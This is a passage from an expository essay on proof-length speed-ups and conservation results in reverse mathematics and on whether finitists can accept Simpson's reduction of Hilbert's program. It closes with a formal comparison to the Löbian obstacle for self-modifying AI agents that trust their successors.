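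Harrington's original argument adds paths infinitely many times, and Avigad had to express this in RCA₀. He described the nth stage with formulas in which n is a variable. RCA₀ proves that if the axioms are forced at stage n, they are forced at stage n + 1. It lacks the induction to conclude that they are forced at every stage, so Avigad used only the stages at which they are forced. These stages are enough for the construction because each is followed by another.

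### Removing Σ₁ induction is expensive

Aleksandar Ignjatović studied the remaining steps in his Berkeley thesis, *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs* (1990). He found that RCA₀ has no significant speed-up over IΣ₁, the theory of numbers with induction for statements of the form "there is a y such that …". But IΣ₁ has a non-elementary speed-up over PRA. *On mathematical instrumentalism* (Caldon and Ignjatović 2005) states this speed-up for PRA as an equational theory, which has no quantifiers. It contrasts this result with theories from reverse mathematics that formalize powerful mathematical principles but have only a polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁.

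The Ackermann–Péter function π(i, x) shows how such a speed-up can arise. Let J(i) be the statement that row i of its table has a value for every x. J(0) is true, because row 0 is x + 1. IΣ₁ proves that J(i) implies J(i + 1), by induction on x. We could therefore prove J(65,536) by applying this implication 65,536 times, but there is a shortcut. Let J₁(i) be the following statement:

> For every j, if J(j), then J(j + 2ⁱ).

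J₁(0) is true, because it means only that J(j) implies J(j + 1). J₁(i) also implies J₁(i + 1), because going down 2ⁱ rows twice is the same as going down 2ⁱ⁺¹ rows. J₁ therefore has the same two properties as J, so we can define J₂ from J₁ in the same way, then J₃ from J₂, and so on.

If we take j = 0, we see that J₁(i) implies J(2ⁱ). The same holds for each later pair, so J₅(0) gives:

$$J_5(0)\Rightarrow J_4(1)\Rightarrow J_3(2)\Rightarrow J_2(4)\Rightarrow J_1(16)\Rightarrow J(65{,}536)$$

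One more definition, J₆, takes us to row 2^65,536. The formulas double in length at each stage, because each contains the previous one twice, but this is negligible compared with the growth of the tower. Pudlák describes a way to avoid the doubling.

We cannot use this shortcut in PRA. To prove J(65,536) in PRA, we must define a primitive recursive function that computes row 65,536. The estimates used to show that π is not primitive recursive also show that each definition by substitution or recursion gets us at most three rows further down the table, so we need more than 21,000 definitions. For row 2^65,536, the number of definitions needed has at least 19,728 digits.

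The statements J₁, J₂, J₃ and so on contain more and more quantifiers, and a translation into PRA has to eliminate all of them. Pudlák notes that super-exponential increases in proof length are typical of conservation results that rely on cut elimination or Herbrand's theorem, as Ferreira's proof of Parsons's theorem does.

J(65,536) is a Π⁰₂ sentence, but Ignjatović showed that the speed-up occurs even for equations without variables. These are the simplest sentences of arithmetic and, on Zach's reading, the only ones Hilbert called "real" in 1927.

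### The cost of Ramsey's theorem for pairs

Patey and Yokoyama, who proved that Ramsey's theorem for pairs is finitistically reducible, asked whether it shortens proofs significantly. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues showed that it does not. A polynomial-time algorithm converts any proof in WKL₀ plus Ramsey's theorem for pairs into an RCA₀ proof, provided the statement proved is a Π⁰₃ sentence, possibly preceded by "for every set X". Their proof uses Avigad's method and a polynomial bound for the finite version of Ramsey's theorem that concerns large sets.

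The weaker base theory RCA₀\* replaces Σ⁰₁ induction with induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, and adds an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. By contrast with the previous result, Ramsey's theorem for pairs has non-elementary speed-up over RCA₀\*, even for sentences that assert only that a number with a checkable property exists.

The reason is that RCA₀\* cannot prove that every infinite set has finite subsets of every size. Call a number k attainable if every infinite set has a subset with k elements. RCA₀\* proves that the product of two attainable numbers is attainable. With Ramsey's theorem, we can also prove that if k is attainable, so is 2^(k/2):

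1. Suppose 2^(k/2) is not attainable. Then some infinite set A has no subset of that size, so we can number its members using only numbers below 2^(k/2).
2. It is possible to colour the pairs of numbers below 2^(k/2) red or blue so that no k of the numbers have all their pairs in one colour. Give each pair from A the colour of the corresponding pair of numbers.
3. By Ramsey's theorem, A has an infinite subset whose pairs all have the same colour. This subset cannot contain k elements, so k is not attainable.

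Attainable numbers are therefore closed under exponentiation, and this makes the much shorter proofs possible.

Other principles shorten proofs less. The chain–antichain principle states that every partial order on the natural numbers has an infinite subset whose elements are either pairwise comparable or pairwise incomparable. In the finite version, k(k − 1) elements guarantee such a subset of size k, so the argument above gives no exponential growth. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, proved that the principle has only a polynomial speed-up over RCA₀\* for Π⁰₃ sentences.

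Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, located the source of the speed-up more precisely by splitting Ramsey's theorem into two parts, which match the two stages of Liu's proof. The cohesive part is the statement that every colouring is stable on some infinite set, and it has a non-elementary speed-up over RCA₀\*. The stable part is the statement that every stable colouring has an infinite single-coloured set, and its speed-up is at most polynomial for Π⁰₃ sentences.

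These results matter if Ganea is right that finitary reasoning does not go beyond the elementary functions. In that case, RCA₀\* is a more suitable base than RCA₀, and reducing Ramsey's theorem to it makes proofs much longer.

The most recent result over the usual base theory extends the polynomial translation to Π⁰₄ sentences. Le Houérou and colleagues had obtained only exponential bounds in their conservation theorem for these sentences, so they asked whether Ramsey's theorem for pairs shortens proofs of them exponentially. In February 2026, Le Houérou and Patey proved that it does not. They changed the definition of largeness so that an application of the pigeonhole principle adds a constant to the exponent instead of doubling it. Their translation is polynomial, but the translated proofs use BΣ⁰₂ as well as RCA₀.

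### Are infinitary methods mere instruments?

For Π⁰₂ sentences, the costs of each step towards PRA are as follows:

| Translation | Increase in size |
|---|---|
| From WKL₀ to RCA₀ | Polynomial |
| From WKL₀ plus Ramsey's theorem for pairs to RCA₀ | Polynomial |
| From RCA₀ to IΣ₁ | Polynomial |
| From IΣ₁ to PRA | Super-exponential |

Removing the infinitary axioms lengthens proofs only a little, even though these axioms assert the existence of non-computable sets. The large increase comes from removing a form of induction that concerns only natural numbers.

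This complicates mathematical instrumentalism, which *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence* defines as the view that some parts of mathematics, typically the abstract ones, are instruments for establishing statements in more elementary parts. Simpson connected this view with conservation in *conservative extensions*, a 1998 message to a mailing list for logicians. If T is conservative over S, he wrote, we can regard the additional axioms of T as "mere instruments" that make proofs easier without committing us to the existence of anything new.

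Le Houérou and Patey suggest that a stronger theory is arguably useful for a class of sentences if it sometimes makes their proofs more than polynomially shorter. By this standard, weak König's lemma is not useful for proving sentences about numbers. However, length is only one measure of usefulness, and a proof that uses infinite paths may be much easier to find or understand than an RCA₀ proof of similar length.

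Σ₁ induction is a far more powerful instrument, but if an instrumentalist claims that we could do without it, we cannot always test the claim by asking for the PRA proof. Ignjatović concluded from his results that certain forms of instrumentalism are untenable. Zach, in *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*, relates this work to the philosopher Michael Detlefsen, who had tried to defend Hilbert's program against Gödel's second theorem.

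The speed-up results concern the worst case, though. Pudlák points out that for strong systems, logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements. J(65,536) is one such statement. The results do not rule out a PRA proof of reasonable length for an ordinary theorem, such as Dirichlet's theorem on primes.

An instrumentalist can also reply that a reduction justifies infinitary proofs without having to replace them. PRA proves that Sieg's function f turns every WKL₀ proof p of a Π⁰₂ sentence into a PRA proof f(p). The proof of this general statement has a fixed length, however long f(p) is. Hilbert similarly wanted one consistency proof to justify all uses of ideal elements, so that mathematicians could go on using them. On this view, a large speed-up makes the stronger system more valuable. This reply convincingly answers the objection that an instrument must be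 replaceable in practice.

But a finitist who doesn't compute and check the PRA proof f(p) knows only that PRA proves the sentence, and still has to infer that the sentence is true. For Π⁰₁ sentences, this inference requires the consistency of PRA, which PRA cannot prove.

It would be enough to know that PRA has no contradictory proof up to a certain length, somewhat greater than that of f(p). PRA can prove this for any particular length n, but Friedman and Pudlák showed that the size of such a proof is at least a fixed positive power of n. If f(p) is as long as a tower of powers of 2, then the consistency proof is also far too long to write down. The finitist therefore has to trust that PRA is consistent even up to that length, without a feasible proof of this in PRA.

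## Judging whether a finitist can accept the reduction

Simpson called his results a "remarkable vindication of Hilbert", and an embarrassing defeat for people who had taken Gödel's theorem to be the end of finitary reduction. His argument has four premises:

1. A finitist understands Π⁰₁ sentences, and finitary proofs need no further justification.
2. A Π⁰₁ sentence has a finitary proof exactly when PRA proves it (one of Tait's theses).
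3. WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences, and PRA itself proves this.
4. WKL₀ contains a large part of ordinary mathematics.

By the first three premises, every Π⁰₁ sentence that WKL₀ proves has a finitary proof and is therefore true. Eastaugh (2018) writes in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* that this makes a theorem such as Heine–Borel a legitimate lemma in proofs of finitary theorems. The fourth premise then implies that mathematicians can carry out a substantial part of Hilbert's program.

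In *On the outside looking in* (2010), the philosopher John Burgess asks whom such an argument is supposed to convince. He thinks Hilbert's real target was the finitism of Leopold Kronecker, which had inspired objections to one of Hilbert's early theorems. Finitists of this kind consider most classical mathematics meaningless. Hilbert hoped to convince them that it is still a valuable instrument for proving the sentences they do understand. If so, Simpson's argument succeeds only if a finitist can follow it using finitary reasoning alone.

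### The conservation theorem needs a finitary proof

Burgess (1999), in *Review of Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, had earlier accepted WKL₀ as a partial realization, provided that the conservation theorem has a finitary proof. Without one, we would be offering the finitist a proof of φ in WKL₀, together with a proof in WKL₀ that such proofs can be trusted. Burgess compared this to telling an atheist to accept a doctrine because the pope has proclaimed it and has also proclaimed his doctrinal pronouncements infallible.

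Sieg's transformation of proofs meets this condition for WKL₀, but some conservation theorems have no known finitary proof. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) adds to WKL₀ a principle modelled on one from set theory, which says roughly that whatever is true of all sets is already true of some smaller collection of them. (This is not the reflection principle about proofs.) The extended system is still conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, but the proof uses an uncountable object. The paper shows that PRA and the 1-consistency of Z₂ would be enough, where 1-consistency means that Z₂ never falsely proves that a number with some checkable property exists. But this assumption implies the consistency of Z₂, which Hilbert wanted to prove. Until someone finds a finitary proof, a finitist has no reason to rely on the extended system, even though it has no new finitary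 consequences.

### From "PRA proves it" to "it is true"

In 2010 Burgess raised a problem that remains even when the conservation theorem has a finitary proof. Eastaugh sets it out with formulas. Let Prov_T(φ) be the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves φ. For every Π⁰₁ sentence φ, the conservation theorem gives the finitist

$$\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{WKL}_0}(\varphi)\rightarrow\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{PRA}}(\varphi)\qquad(1)$$

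To trust WKL₀ as a whole, the finitist needs

$$\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{WKL}_0}(\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi\qquad(2)$$

To get from (1) to (2), we need the reflection principle for PRA, restricted to Π⁰₁ sentences:

$$\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{PRA}}(\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi\qquad(3)$$

One instance of (3) is

$$\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{PRA}}(0=1)\rightarrow 0=1$$

This instance amounts to Con(PRA), which PRA does not prove. By Simpson's second premise, a finitist can't prove it either, and so can't prove (3) or (2).

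Infinite sets are not the source of this problem. WKL₀ contains PRA, so (2) implies (3), and the conservation theorem shows that (3) implies (2). It is therefore exactly as hard for a finitist to endorse WKL₀ as to endorse PRA. We can also say precisely what is missing. Consistency is enough to guarantee that the Π⁰₁ theorems of a system are true, so PRA proves, for each Π⁰₁ sentence φ,

$$\mathrm{Con}(\mathsf{PRA})\rightarrow\bigl(\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{WKL}_0}(\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi\bigr)$$

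The only thing the finitist lacks is the single sentence Con(PRA).

### Checking each proof and endorsing the system

Burgess's objection does not affect individual theorems. A finitist who applies Sieg's function f to a WKL₀ proof and checks the result has an ordinary finitary proof of the theorem. The finitist does not need to believe that PRA is reliable, or even know that the proof belongs to a system called PRA.

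The finitist runs into difficulty when trying to accept all such proofs in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Tait's theses do not help, because they describe finitism from outside. To the finitist, f is only a procedure that turns proofs in one formal system into proofs in another. The general claim that every proof in the second system is finitary amounts to reflection for PRA. The encyclopedia cites Marcus Giaquinto (1983) and Walter Dean (2015) on this point.

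The Ackermann–Péter function presented a similar difficulty, because a finitist can accept any given row of its table but not all the rows at once. Any finite selection of PRA's axioms involves only finitely many functions, and one primitive recursive function can evaluate every expression built from these. PRA can use it to prove that the selected axioms are consistent. But no primitive recursive function can evaluate every primitive recursive function. If one could, we could define a new primitive recursive function that differs from the nth one at input n, for every n, and it would have to differ from itself. So the finitist can endorse any given finite part of PRA, but not the whole.

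If Dean is right about implicit commitment, finitists who refuse to assert (3) are being consistent rather than overcautious. Many logicians hold that anyone who accepts a system is implicitly committed to its reflection principle, since it would be odd to accept all the axioms and doubt what follows from them. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories* reports Dean's reply that this commitment may clash with the reasons for accepting the system. Tait's finitism is one of his examples. The meaning of finite iteration supports each definition by primitive recursion as it comes up, but not a claim about all such definitions together.

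The same limitation affects the negative half of Simpson's classification. Eastaugh writes that a finitist can see that the Heine–Borel theorem is reducible and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is not. The first claim is correct because the finitist can check the proofs, but the second needs an extra assumption. A finitist can verify that RCA₀ and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem together prove Con(PRA). But the finitist must also know that PRA does not prove Con(PRA) to conclude that no conservative system containing RCA₀ proves the theorem, and this is true only if PRA is consistent. If PRA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and every system would be conservative over it. Eastaugh makes a parallel point about a predicativist. If she accepts only ACA₀, she can't prove in the usual way that Π¹₁-CA₀ goes beyond it, because that proof would show that ACA₀ is consistent.

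Predicativists also face Burgess's objection when they use ATR₀. They can prove that ATR₀ is conservative over a series of predicative systems, but to accept its consequences in advance they would have to know that every system in the series is predicative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this knowledge depends on the ordinal Γ₀, which marks the end of the series and which predicativists cannot recognize as well defined if the analysis is correct. A reduction to Peano arithmetic leaves a similar gap, and so does a formal proof by which an AI system tries to justify trusting its successor.

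### Accepting theorems one at a time

One reply to Burgess is that finitists can use WKL₀ without endorsing it. They can use it to find theorems, then convert each proof and check the result. Simpson had already admitted that his theorem-by-theorem method lacks the "grand sweep" of Hilbert's plan, and he challenged critics to find a better one. If Burgess is right, the method is piecemeal in a second way, since finitists must also check the finitary consequences one by one.

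In practice, this works only for theorems whose PRA proofs are of manageable length, so it helps the finitist least when WKL₀ shortens the proof most.

### Endorsing a smaller system

Burgess himself suggested another way out, which Eastaugh describes. Replace WKL₀ with WKL₀\*, which is the weaker base theory RCA₀\* plus weak König's lemma. For Π⁰₁ sentences, WKL₀\* is conservative over elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory of numbers that has induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers and an axiom that 2ˣ always exists. EA is much weaker than PRA, and Sieg gave a finitary proof of this conservation result in 1991. The finitist can now complete both steps:

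$$\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{WKL}_0^*}(\varphi)\rightarrow\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathsf{EA}}(\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi$$

PRA proves the second step because it can prove that EA is consistent. Every function that EA proves total is elementary, and the primitive recursive function that takes x to a tower of x twos eventually exceeds each of them. Using this function, PRA can prove that the complicated intermediate lemmas can be removed from any EA proof and that what remains does not end in a contradiction. The finitist can therefore accept all the Π⁰₁ theorems of WKL₀\* without first converting their proofs.

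The drawback is that WKL₀\* covers less mathematics than WKL₀. Eastaugh reports that it still proves many but not all of the ordinary theorems of WKL₀. It can't prove, for example, that a tower of x twos exists for every x. The solution also depends on EA being well inside the limits of finitary reasoning. If Ganea is right that finitary reasoning does not go beyond the elementary functions, EA is at or beyond the boundary, and the finitist can't endorse it, just as Tait's finitist can't endorse PRA.

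### Allowing the finitist more

The objection also disappears if finitary reasoning extends beyond PRA. Hilbert's school accepted as finitary a consistency proof for a system that corresponds to PRA. A finitist who agrees with them can prove Con(PRA) and therefore (2), and so can endorse WKL₀ as a whole. But this finitist must give up Simpson's second premise, and will be unable to endorse any stronger formal system that captures the wider methods.

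In 1979 Michael Detlefsen argued that finitists may use a restricted form of the ω-rule, which lets one infer "for every x, F(x)" from proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Schirn and Niebergall's argument against Tait shows that the finitist can derive Con(PRA) with such a rule if a finitary proof that every instance is provable is enough to apply it. Aleksandar Ignjatović, among others, has criticized Detlefsen's position.

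Sergei Artemov instead questions whether Con(T) is the right way to express consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he treats the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a series of sentences, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each n. To prove the series, one gives a primitive recursive function that finds a proof of each sentence, and a proof in Peano arithmetic that the function always works. Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in this sense. But such proofs add no new theorems to it, as Artemov acknowledges in *Provability of Consistency* (2026), so a finitist would still have to infer that every sentence in the series is true from the fact that each has a proof.

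### Is this still Hilbert's program?

Wilfried Sieg, whose transformation of proofs Simpson relies on, objected in 1990 that Simpson had misread Hilbert. He suggested that the project might be better described as a partial realization of Kronecker's views. His objection has some merit, since Hilbert refused to give up any of classical mathematics, whereas Simpson divides it into theorems that have a finitary reduction and those that do not.

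Simpson had considered a similar complaint about reverse mathematics. Hilbert believed that all of infinitary mathematics was reducible, so he had no reason to look for a boundary between what is reducible and what is not. After Gödel showed that this boundary exists, finding it became part of learning how far the program can go. Simpson thought Hilbert would have recognized something of his own intention in this work. Simpson also did not want to discard the irreducible theorems. He hoped that experience with finitary reductions would help justify more mathematics by other methods. This answers the comparison with Kronecker fairly well, but it does not show that Hilbert would have been satisfied with a reduction that the finitist must apply case by case.

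A different criticism is that Hilbert's program never required conservation. Detlefsen asks which soundness condition a follower of Hilbert should place on ideal mathematics. One could require only that it never prove a false real sentence. Z₂ meets this requirement if it is consistent, although it is not conservative over PRA. A theorem such as Bolzano–Weierstrass might therefore be acceptable under this weaker condition even though it is irreducible.

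However, the finitist would still need a reason to believe that Z₂ meets the weaker standard. For Π⁰₁ sentences, meeting it is equivalent to the consistency of Z₂, which PRA cannot prove. Dropping the requirement of conservation therefore weakens the goal without giving the finitist a new way to reach it. For WKL₀, by contrast, the finitist can prove a conservation theorem.

Critics could also object that WKL₀ is an artificial system, whose proofs are sometimes much harder than the standard ones. Simpson replied that the two kinds of proof differ no more than Euler's calculations with infinitely small quantities differ from Weierstrass's versions of them, and Hilbert had taken Weierstrass as a model. He also pointed out that weak König's lemma expresses compactness, which mathematicians use everywhere. Eastaugh agrees that WKL₀ is a natural stopping point for mathematics, but observes that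 Simpson's argument applies equally well to WKL₀⁺ and to WKL₀ plus Ramsey's theorem for pairs.

### What a reduction shows about infinite objects

Even a reduction that a finitist fully accepts might have little philosophical significance. Hofweber (2000), in *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool*, points out that the word "reduction" is misleading. A proof-theoretic reduction shows that two systems agree on a class of sentences. It doesn't show that one theory is a special case of the other, as reductions in science do, or that one kind of thing is another, as when philosophers reduce mental events to physical events. So it doesn't show that infinite sets are finite objects.

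Hofweber's example is a physical theory written as a formal system T. By a well-known theorem, one can translate the language of T into the language of arithmetic so that Peano arithmetic plus Con(T) proves the translation of every axiom of T. But physics is about physical objects, and such a translation does not make it a branch of number theory.

He also questions the step from conservation to instrumentalism. If T is conservative over a finitary system, mathematicians can use T as a tool for proving finitary sentences, but it does not follow that T *is* such a tool or that they should regard it as one. Mathematicians did not develop the theory of real numbers to prove theorems about whole numbers, and most of them have other reasons to study it. Simpson's results are compatible with this, since they show that infinitary methods are safe for one purpose and do not settle what other purposes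 those methods serve.

Hofweber describes a position on which a reduction would matter more. Suppose that statements of arithmetic are objectively true or false, but that mathematicians merely stipulate that infinite sets exist and what properties they have. Inconsistent stipulations describe nothing, so someone who holds this view needs to know, as a matter of objective fact, that the stipulations are consistent. A consistency proof in arithmetic establishes this. The position is close to Hilbert's treatment of ideal elements. But whether a branch of mathematics rests on stipulation depends largely on what people were doing when they introduced it, and no theorem of logic can settle that.

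### Does a reduction make mathematics more reliable?

Few people doubt that the usual systems are consistent. Hofweber notes that even philosophers who reject set theory as a foundation for mathematics rarely doubt it. He adds that if someone found a contradiction in the axioms for the real numbers, we would probably correct the axioms, as mathematicians did when they found contradictions in their reasoning about sets, rather than conclude that there are no real numbers.

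Simpson conceded that reducing infinitary proofs to finitary ones gives us no more confidence that the infinitary proofs are formally correct. Anyone who doubts a step in a WKL₀ proof can check that step directly. But he argued that the reduction does show that the finitary conclusions of these proofs "are true in the real world". He wanted to answer writers such as Eugene Wigner and Morris Kline, who had called the success of mathematics in science inexplicable or denied that mathematics contains any truth.

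But a finitist cannot prove scheme (2), which says that all these conclusions are true. Simpson's defence therefore works best for people who are not strict finitists. If they believe that PRA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do, they can conclude that every Π⁰₁ theorem of WKL₀ is true, without assuming that any infinite set exists. Strict finitists can reach this conclusion only for the theorems whose PRA proofs they have checked, or for all the Π⁰₁ theorems of a smaller system such as WKL₀\*. Hilbert wanted to give them a single finitary proof that would cover all of mathematics, and Simpson's results do not provide one.

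## The same problem for an AI system that must trust its successor

A finitist can check the converted version of any given WKL₀ proof, but cannot prove in advance that all such proofs have true conclusions. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a similar difficulty for AI systems that modify themselves, in a draft paper titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The paper concerns an agent that acts only on proofs of safety and wants to build a successor that does the same. They use the word "tiling" because a property should repeat from one agent to the next, like tiles across a floor.

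### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic and can describe the agent's surroundings. Let Safe(a) be the sentence of T stating that action a is safe. The agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a) in T.

Building a successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that building it is safe. The agent knows from the successor's design that it will take an action only if T proves that action safe. But the agent usually can't work out which actions these will be, since a successor whose every action it could predict would be no cleverer than the agent itself. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that trust come from general reasoning about the successor's properties, without predicting its actions, which is called the Vingean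 principle.

The agent therefore needs to prove, for every action a,

$$\mathrm{Prov}_T(\mathrm{Safe}(a))\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(a)$$

This seems a modest requirement, because the agent already relies on T for its own decisions.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Löb's theorem shows that the requirement is far from modest:

> If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The proof uses Gödel's coding to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". We can then derive φ in four steps:

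1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". T can also verify the proof of L, so it proves that T proves L. Hence T proves φ. T can reproduce this whole argument, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
3. This statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can verify that proof too, so it proves that T proves L. By step 2, T proves φ.

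If φ is 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now let φ be Safe(a). The Löbian obstacle is that if T proved that any action it proves safe is in fact safe, it would prove every action safe, even harmful ones. If T also proved that some action is unsafe, it would be inconsistent.

The agent lacks the reflection principle for T, restricted to sentences about safety. In Burgess's objection, the finitist lacks the same principle for PRA. The comparison is especially close if "safe" means that some checkable condition will hold at every future moment, because Safe(a) is then a Π⁰₁ sentence and the agent lacks only the single sentence Con(T).

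Like the finitist, the agent can still accept conclusions one at a time by checking their proofs. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a self-modifying system whose mathematical results count only if the proof checker Lean verifies them. But a successor that must submit every proof for approval isn't acting independently.

Self-reference also limits other ways of checking a successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies an agent that must verify a proposed modification before adopting it. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets us write programs whose behaviour depends on their own code, much as L depends on its own provability.

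### Trust that runs out

T cannot prove its own reflection principle, but a stronger system can. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₃ can prove that whatever T₂ proves safe is safe, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T₂.

| Generation | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
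| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | Only systems weaker than T₀ |

The fourth agent is in the same position as the original one. It can approve a successor that uses a much weaker system, just as PRA can prove that EA is consistent, but this gives up still more reasoning power. The earlier steps already gave up some, such as the ability to prove that T₀ is consistent, which T₁ has and T₀ lacks.

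Starting with infinitely many layers doesn't help. Let T_ω be the system that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent using T_ω can trust each Tₙ but not T_ω itself, so it must choose a successor with finitely many layers, and the layers run out as before. Adding layers beyond T_ω, numbered by larger ordinals, doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### Infinite sequences of agents

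We might try to avoid the descent with an infinite sequence of systems U₀, U₁, U₂, …, where each Uₙ consists of T plus the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁. Every agent could then approve a successor.

Löb's theorem rules this out too. Suppose T proves that every system in the sequence is inconsistent. Each Uₙ contains T, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Uₙ also proves, by reflection, that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Uₙ is inconsistent. T can carry out this argument, so it proves "if T proves that all these systems are inconsistent, then they are". By Löb's theorem, T proves that they are all inconsistent, and by the same argument they are.

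Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition that Uₙ trusts Uₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in some theory much stronger than T, such as set theory. If set theory is consistent, a finite computation confirms the condition for any given n, so each system trusts the next. But T can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore fails. Being able to prove each instance but not the general statement is a difficulty for the finitist, but here it prevents a contradiction.

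The drawback is that every Uₙ proves that set theory is inconsistent, because adding the consistency of set theory to Uₙ would make the condition hold for every n, and the earlier argument would then produce a contradiction. Uₙ is consistent, so its Π⁰₁ theorems are still true. But it also proves the false existence claim that some number codes a contradiction in set theory, and we would not want an AI system to act on beliefs of that kind.

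Their other construction uses a single system, T_κ, with a new constant κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. Its additional axioms have the form

$$\kappa>0\;\rightarrow\;\bigl(\mathrm{Prov}_{T_\kappa}(\varphi(\kappa))\rightarrow\varphi(\kappa-1)\bigr)$$

For example, if a successor proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided that κ is positive.

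If T is true of the ordinary natural numbers, then so are the axioms, whatever value κ has. The proof is by induction. When κ is 0, the axioms require nothing. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then anything that T_κ proves about κ is true of n. When κ is n + 1, κ − 1 is n, so the axioms are true again.

Parent and successor can now use the same system, and the guarantee shrinks by only one step. But T_κ cannot prove that κ is positive, because it could then prove its own consistency. We know that κ can be as large as we like, but the agent does not. It is also unclear what κ should mean to an agent making real decisions.

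### "Assertible" in place of "true"

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a machine that may perform an action only after verifying some sentence A. Suppose it builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The report establishes that A is provable, but the machine cannot conclude that A is true without checking the proof line by line. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. A finitist faces this situation when Sieg's transformation produces a PRA proof too long to write down.

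One remedy is to let the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable. But suppose the condition for acting is "for every n, A(n)", and the machine proves that each A(n) is provable. It cannot in general conclude that "for every n, A(n)" is provable, so the new rule does not let it act.

Weaver's remedy is to add to the system a predicate "assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include the following:

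- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A and "if A, then B" are assertible, so is B.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

No axiom leads from "A is assertible" back to A. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic for statements about assertibility, because assuming that every sentence is either assertible or not would make a contradiction assertible.

A further axiom states that all the basic axioms are assertible. The extended system can then prove that each of its theorems is assertible by the usual soundness argument, since the axioms are assertible and each step of a proof preserves assertibility. Replacing "true" with "assertible" avoids Löb's theorem, which concerns only the step from "provable" to the sentence itself.

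Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, and also when it knows that each A(n) is provable.

This approach gives up a proof that the permitted actions satisfy the original condition, so the agent's designers have to supply that assurance from outside. Weaver proves that if the original system's axioms are all true, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency of the original system does not guarantee this. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent system, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the agent may take any action.

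A successor that acts on its own is harder to handle than an assistant, because the parent must approve all its future decisions at once. Weaver suggests either forbidding the successor to act or using repeated assertibility. With repeated assertibility, the first agent needs to prove only a statement in which "it is assertible that" appears κ₁ times before "this action will achieve the goal". The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and each later agent needs one fewer than the agent before it. The constants have no definite values, so the sequence never has to end. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard, like those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and doubts that the problem as they posed it has a standard solution.

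Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that basic tiling works if an agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Here too, someone outside the agent must judge that what the system proves safe is safe.

### Giving up introspection

The proof of Löb's theorem needs self-reference and three properties of provability in T. If T proves A and "if A, then B", it proves B. If T proves A, it proves that it proves A. T can also prove that it has the second property.

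*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief have similar properties. Many logics of knowledge also include the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ" and assume that the agent knows the axioms. If the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, the proof of Löb's theorem then shows that it knows every sentence, including false ones.

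Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that knowledge is true but drops the principle that an agent that knows or believes something also knows or believes that it does. Each of the two resulting logics has a weaker requirement instead. In one, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it doesn't know φ. In the other, an agent that believes φ does not know that it doesn't know φ. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic, so an agent can know that whatever it knows is true, without absurd consequences.

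These logics are meant for humanlike agents with incomplete information about the world. They are less helpful for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, whose beliefs are theorems of T. Any system that contains enough arithmetic can verify its own proofs by a finite computation, so the discarded principle is a mathematical fact for such an agent.

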